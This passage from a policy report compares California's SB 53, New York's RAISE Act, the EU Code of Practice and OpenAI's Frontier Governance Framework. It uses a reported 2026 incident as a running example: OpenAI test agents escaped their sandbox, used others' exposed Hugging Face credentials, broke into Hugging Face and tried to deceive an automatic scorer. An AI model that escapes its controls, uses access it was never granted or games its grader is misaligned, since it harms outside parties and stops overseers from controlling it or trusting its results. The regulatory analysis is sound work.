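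The claim is plausible, especially since the safeguards work in different ways. METR did not investigate the claim but thought the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. However, the review model judged actions that the agents had taken when it was not in place. If it had been blocking those actions, such persistent agents might have looked for another way through.

The claim is also more reassuring about customers' use of the models than about OpenAI's next test. OpenAI still needs to measure what a model can do, and it switches off some safeguards to do so. During such a test, safety depends mainly on the sandbox, the monitoring and the model's own behaviour, all of which failed in July.

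### State investigations and California's lawsuit

State officials began to investigate within weeks. According to the Iowa Attorney General, a coalition of attorneys general argued that OpenAI's failure to ensure the safety of its products posed an imminent risk of substantial harm to their states. Alabama's Attorney General announced a subpoena on 24 August (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

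California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, approved OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 under a binding agreement that included security commitments. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported in September that he had opened an investigation into the break-in.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) that the state considers the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI has described the incident as a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" involving impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents.

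The warnings in May, June and early July support California's argument that OpenAI could have foreseen another escape. It is harder to show that the company could have foreseen an attack on Hugging Face in particular. OpenAI's investigation found that in May, agents in an unrelated training run had used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials without permission. California's case would be stronger if OpenAI staff knew about this before July.

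## Legal requirements in California and the European Union

Frontier safety frameworks began as voluntary promises. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), also called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, now requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable models, and they can meet those duties by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

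| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| Main risks | Help with weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes, loss of control | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and other systemic risks the provider identifies |
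| Report on a new model | Published by the time of release | Sent to the EU's AI Office by the time of release, with a public summary where necessary |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

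### California's SB 53

The Californian law, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first of its kind in the United States and less strict than a bill the governor vetoed in 2024. A California Assembly analysis called the approach "very light-touch". A framework must describe how the company sets thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and responds to incidents, but the company chooses the thresholds and safeguards. The law does not require outside assessment, though six companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors under a White House accord of September 2026.

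SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
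- evade the control of its developer or user

The condition about human oversight leaves out much of the misuse that developers test for. In the espionage campaign of September 2025, people chose the targets and approved the main steps. A similar campaign that did billions of dollars of damage might not meet the definition, because people supervised it. The law more clearly covers a model that attacks a power grid on its own than one that helps a criminal attack it.

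A company can now face a penalty for failing to follow its own framework, which it could once do without legal consequences. This gives companies a reason to promise less. Outsiders can check whether Meta applied its 75% threshold for hacking puzzles, but it would be hard to prove that Google DeepMind had failed to consult "the appropriate governance function". The maximum penalty is also small. It is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million a year, and a smaller share for larger companies.

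California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), the attorney general calls OpenAI a "public nuisance" and accuses it of misleading the public about safety. He wants a court to make the company change its practices and give up any profits it made from them. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified.

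The federal government could still limit California's role. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order of 11 December 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order does not repeal those laws, but SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

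### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the final version of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*, large developers will have to publish and follow a framework and report safety incidents. The final version uses California's $500 million revenue threshold. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that lawmakers cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of the original amounts, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

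New York also goes further than California in one respect. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will have the power to make rules. The office could therefore add detail as the technology changes, without waiting for new legislation.

### The EU Code of Practice

The Code is optional, and companies can show that they comply with the AI Act in other ways. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to demand information, access models and order recalls were due to begin a year later. In a statement reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter expected it to apply to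 only about 5 to 15 companies.

The Code is much more specific than SB 53 about what a framework must contain. For each of the four main risks, a company must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must add a safety margin to account for weak elicitation, safeguards that fail and improvements after testing. A company that cannot show that the risk is acceptable may not proceed with the model.

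Companies must also involve independent evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or they cannot find anyone qualified. The Code gives 20 working days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. SecureBio, an outside evaluator, assessed GPT-6.2 Astra fairly thoroughly but had at most 15 working days between getting access to the model and delivering its final report.

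The company's report to the AI Office must compare the model's risk when safeguards are in place with the risk from its full ability. It must also include at least five randomly chosen examples from each relevant test. The company may remove material from the report only if national security law requires it. European regulators should therefore see details that developers leave out of public system cards, though the public may see much less.

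The Hugging Face break-in shows how differently California and the European Union treat incidents. Under California's SB 53, a developer must report an incident that causes no death, injury or catastrophic damage only if a model deceives the developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to bring it out does not count. OpenAI's agents escaped their controls, but METR found that they were mainly trying to deceive an automatic scorer, so it is doubtful that OpenAI had to report the break-in.

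The Code's list of serious cybersecurity breaches includes cyberattacks. If the break-in was serious enough, OpenAI had to report it within five days of learning that its models were involved, which would have made the deadline 25 July. OpenAI announced the incident publicly on 21 July, but a company with a less visible victim might not have disclosed it.

### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

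OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for these laws, on 28 May 2026. It serves as OpenAI's published framework in California and as the public summary of its framework in the EU. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and that the new document applies relevant parts of it to specific legal duties.

OpenAI's new document sets a far lower bar for severe harm than its Preparedness Framework, which sets the bar at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The new definition includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. This follows SB 53 closely, except that the law also counts serious injuries. A chemical attack that killed 10 people and seriously injured 200 would therefore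 meet the legal definition but not OpenAI's figure. OpenAI may still treat such an attack as severe, because it introduces the figure with "including".

The framework covers four risk areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For cyberattacks and weapons it has three tiers. The first describes limited help, and the second and third largely repeat the High and Critical thresholds of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI lowered the financial damage that counts as severe by a factor of a hundred or more, but barely changed the level of ability that separates one tier from the next. These choices can be consistent, because a model that helps a novice make a known chemical weapon could contribute to an attack that kills 60 people or 6,000. But the lower figure doesn't necessarily make OpenAI's tests stricter.

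Loss of control covers deception and resistance to human control as well as AI self-improvement, the narrower category in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI describes most of these tiers as exploratory. It explicitly includes nuclear and radiological weapons but builds its safeguards mainly against biological and chemical ones, for the reasons it gave in the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI's listed security measures include running its models in sandboxes "with restricted egress by default", meaning limited connections to the outside. Less than two months after OpenAI published this, its test agents reached the internet through a shared service. SB 53 penalises a company for not following its framework, but it does not specify whether installing a control that then fails counts as not following it.

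### Persuasion and manipulation

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It said it would address the risk through its rules for how models behave, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. Google DeepMind did the opposite that September, adding a critical capability level for harmful manipulation. It was concerned that someone could misuse a highly manipulative model to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. The new level built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people.

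Manipulation then returned to OpenAI's policies because of European law. It is one of the four main risks in the Code, which defines it as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. Manipulation is not among the three kinds of conduct in SB 53, so OpenAI would have had much less reason to include it without the Code.

In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI refers to a "risk tier" for harmful manipulation but does not describe any tiers. It calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may address this risk better than testing beforehand. For the other three risk areas, OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm.

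A good argument for OpenAI's preference is that the effect of an influence operation depends on who sees the material and whether they trust its source, which a test of the model cannot establish. OpenAI's investigators could judge the campaign against Sanae Takaichi by its actual posts. But they found those posts by following the operator's requests to ChatGPT, and they would have had no requests to follow if the operator had run a model on their own computer. Monitoring for mass campaigns may also miss an attempt to manipulate one official over several weeks.

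Google DeepMind's threshold requires a different kind of evidence, a comparison between people who talk to a model that is trying to influence them and people who get the same message in another way. If 30% of the first group and 20% of the second changed a financial decision, the model would have added 10 percentage points. Such a trial is possible, but volunteers making small decisions in a study may not behave like voters or ministers. Replacing them with simulated people, as Jones and colleagues did with GPT-4, gives even weaker evidence.

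The Code lets companies use criteria other than measurable tiers only for risks outside its four main ones. Manipulation is one of the four, so companies need measurable tiers for it. OpenAI's public summary doesn't meet this requirement, though the company may have given the AI Office a fuller version. Other companies also seem to find manipulation difficult to assess. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the Commission's taskforce for companies that signed the Code discussed how to identify manipulation scenarios.

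### Harms below the catastrophic level

Most fraud falls far below these thresholds. If each of the 25,000 people who talked to the fake dating profiles described in Anthropic's September report had lost $10,000, the total would have been $250 million, a quarter of California's threshold. Paid workers also supervised part of the operation, and many separate deceptions might not count as a single incident. Extortion of one company, sexual images made without consent and harmful advice to one user would normally fall below the threshold too.

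Developers deal with such harms mainly through usage policies (the rules customers must accept), refusals, monitoring and account bans. Anthropic used these measures against the dating network. Usage policies do not usually link a measured level of ability to a decision about release, so a model can pass every test in a frontier safety framework and still make ordinary fraud much cheaper. Cohere's framework is an exception because it deals mainly with harms of this kind.

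Courts and other laws cover some of the rest. The ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* describes a case that combines consumer protection, negligence and public nuisance claims. The complaint cites the suicide of a 16-year-old who had talked extensively with ChatGPT. According to ZwillGen (2025), states are also considering bills on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. A lawsuit can compensate people or change a company's conduct, but usually only after someone has been harmed.

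The EU Code covers smaller-scale harm than the American laws do. A company must report an incident if its model's involvement led to a single death or serious harm to one person's health. It must also consider risks such as illegal content and damage to public mental health when it decides which risks are systemic. A pattern of individual cases can therefore give the company grounds to reassess the model.

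### Tools, computing time and several models together

The Code covers the differences between configurations shown by the Pro versions and the ARC-AGI-3 results. Testers must be at least as good at elicitation as the attackers in the company's scenarios, and must use tools and scaffolds like those they expect customers to have. A company must update its report if new tools or more computing time materially change what a model can do. If the company is releasing the change itself, it must finish the new assessment first.

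Under this rule, OpenAI could not sell a materially more capable Pro version in Europe using an outdated assessment, although it might share the updated results only with the AI Office. OpenAI's narrower summary of the rule gives examples of reasons for an update, including further training and riskier uses of the model, but not extra tools or computing time. These are only examples, so OpenAI must still meet the full requirement.

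SB 53 does less to address improvements made after a model's release. It requires a new public report for a "substantially modified" model, and each company describes in its framework how it decides what that means. If someone outside the company built a better scaffold for the model, the law would not necessarily require a new report.

The passage most relevant to several models used together is an appendix to the European Commission's Code that lists possible sources of systemic risk. These include access to tools, "including other AI models/systems", interactions with other AI models, and collusion between models. A company must take these sources into account when it identifies risks.

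The Code does not require a company to test its model together with another company's. The company must assess risks "stemming from the model", and it writes its own scenarios. If a scenario includes an attacker who also has an open-weight model that never refuses, the rule about matching attackers' abilities gives testers a strong reason to use such a model too. If the company leaves that attacker out, the testing rules do not require it to use a second model. Elsewhere, the Code treats other models as substitutes, exempting a company from its security requirements for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

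SB 53 imposes light requirements, but its definition of catastrophic risk covers some harms that a model causes together with other tools. It excludes harm from a model "in combination with other software" only if the model did not materially contribute. A model that supplies one necessary part of an attack could therefore count as a catastrophic risk, as it could under Meta's current standard. The law also excludes information that people can get in a similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer could therefore cite a library book that contains the same information, but not a rival's chatbot, which comparisons of marginal risk allow it to cite.

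It is less clear that a model provides "expert-level assistance" with a weapon if it answers only harmless questions and another model does the rest of the work. SB 53 might also not apply to the second model's developer if that model took less computing to train. Even if the combination of models meets the definition, the law only requires the first developer to explain how it assesses catastrophic risks and does not prescribe a test.

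OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework shows how little effect these provisions have had in practice. OpenAI wrote it to comply with both laws, and it refers to models with tools, better scaffolds and laboratory equipment. But it does not commit OpenAI to testing what an attacker could do with an OpenAI model and another developer's model together.

The AI Office is better placed than any single company to look for such combinations, because it receives nearly complete reports from every developer that follows the Code. It could notice that one model is strong at a step that another's safeguards leave open, and ask both companies to test the models together. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that in July 2026 the office discussed supplementing pre-release tests with information about how people use models. This information would help the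 office choose which pairs to examine, but the Code does not require it to examine any.
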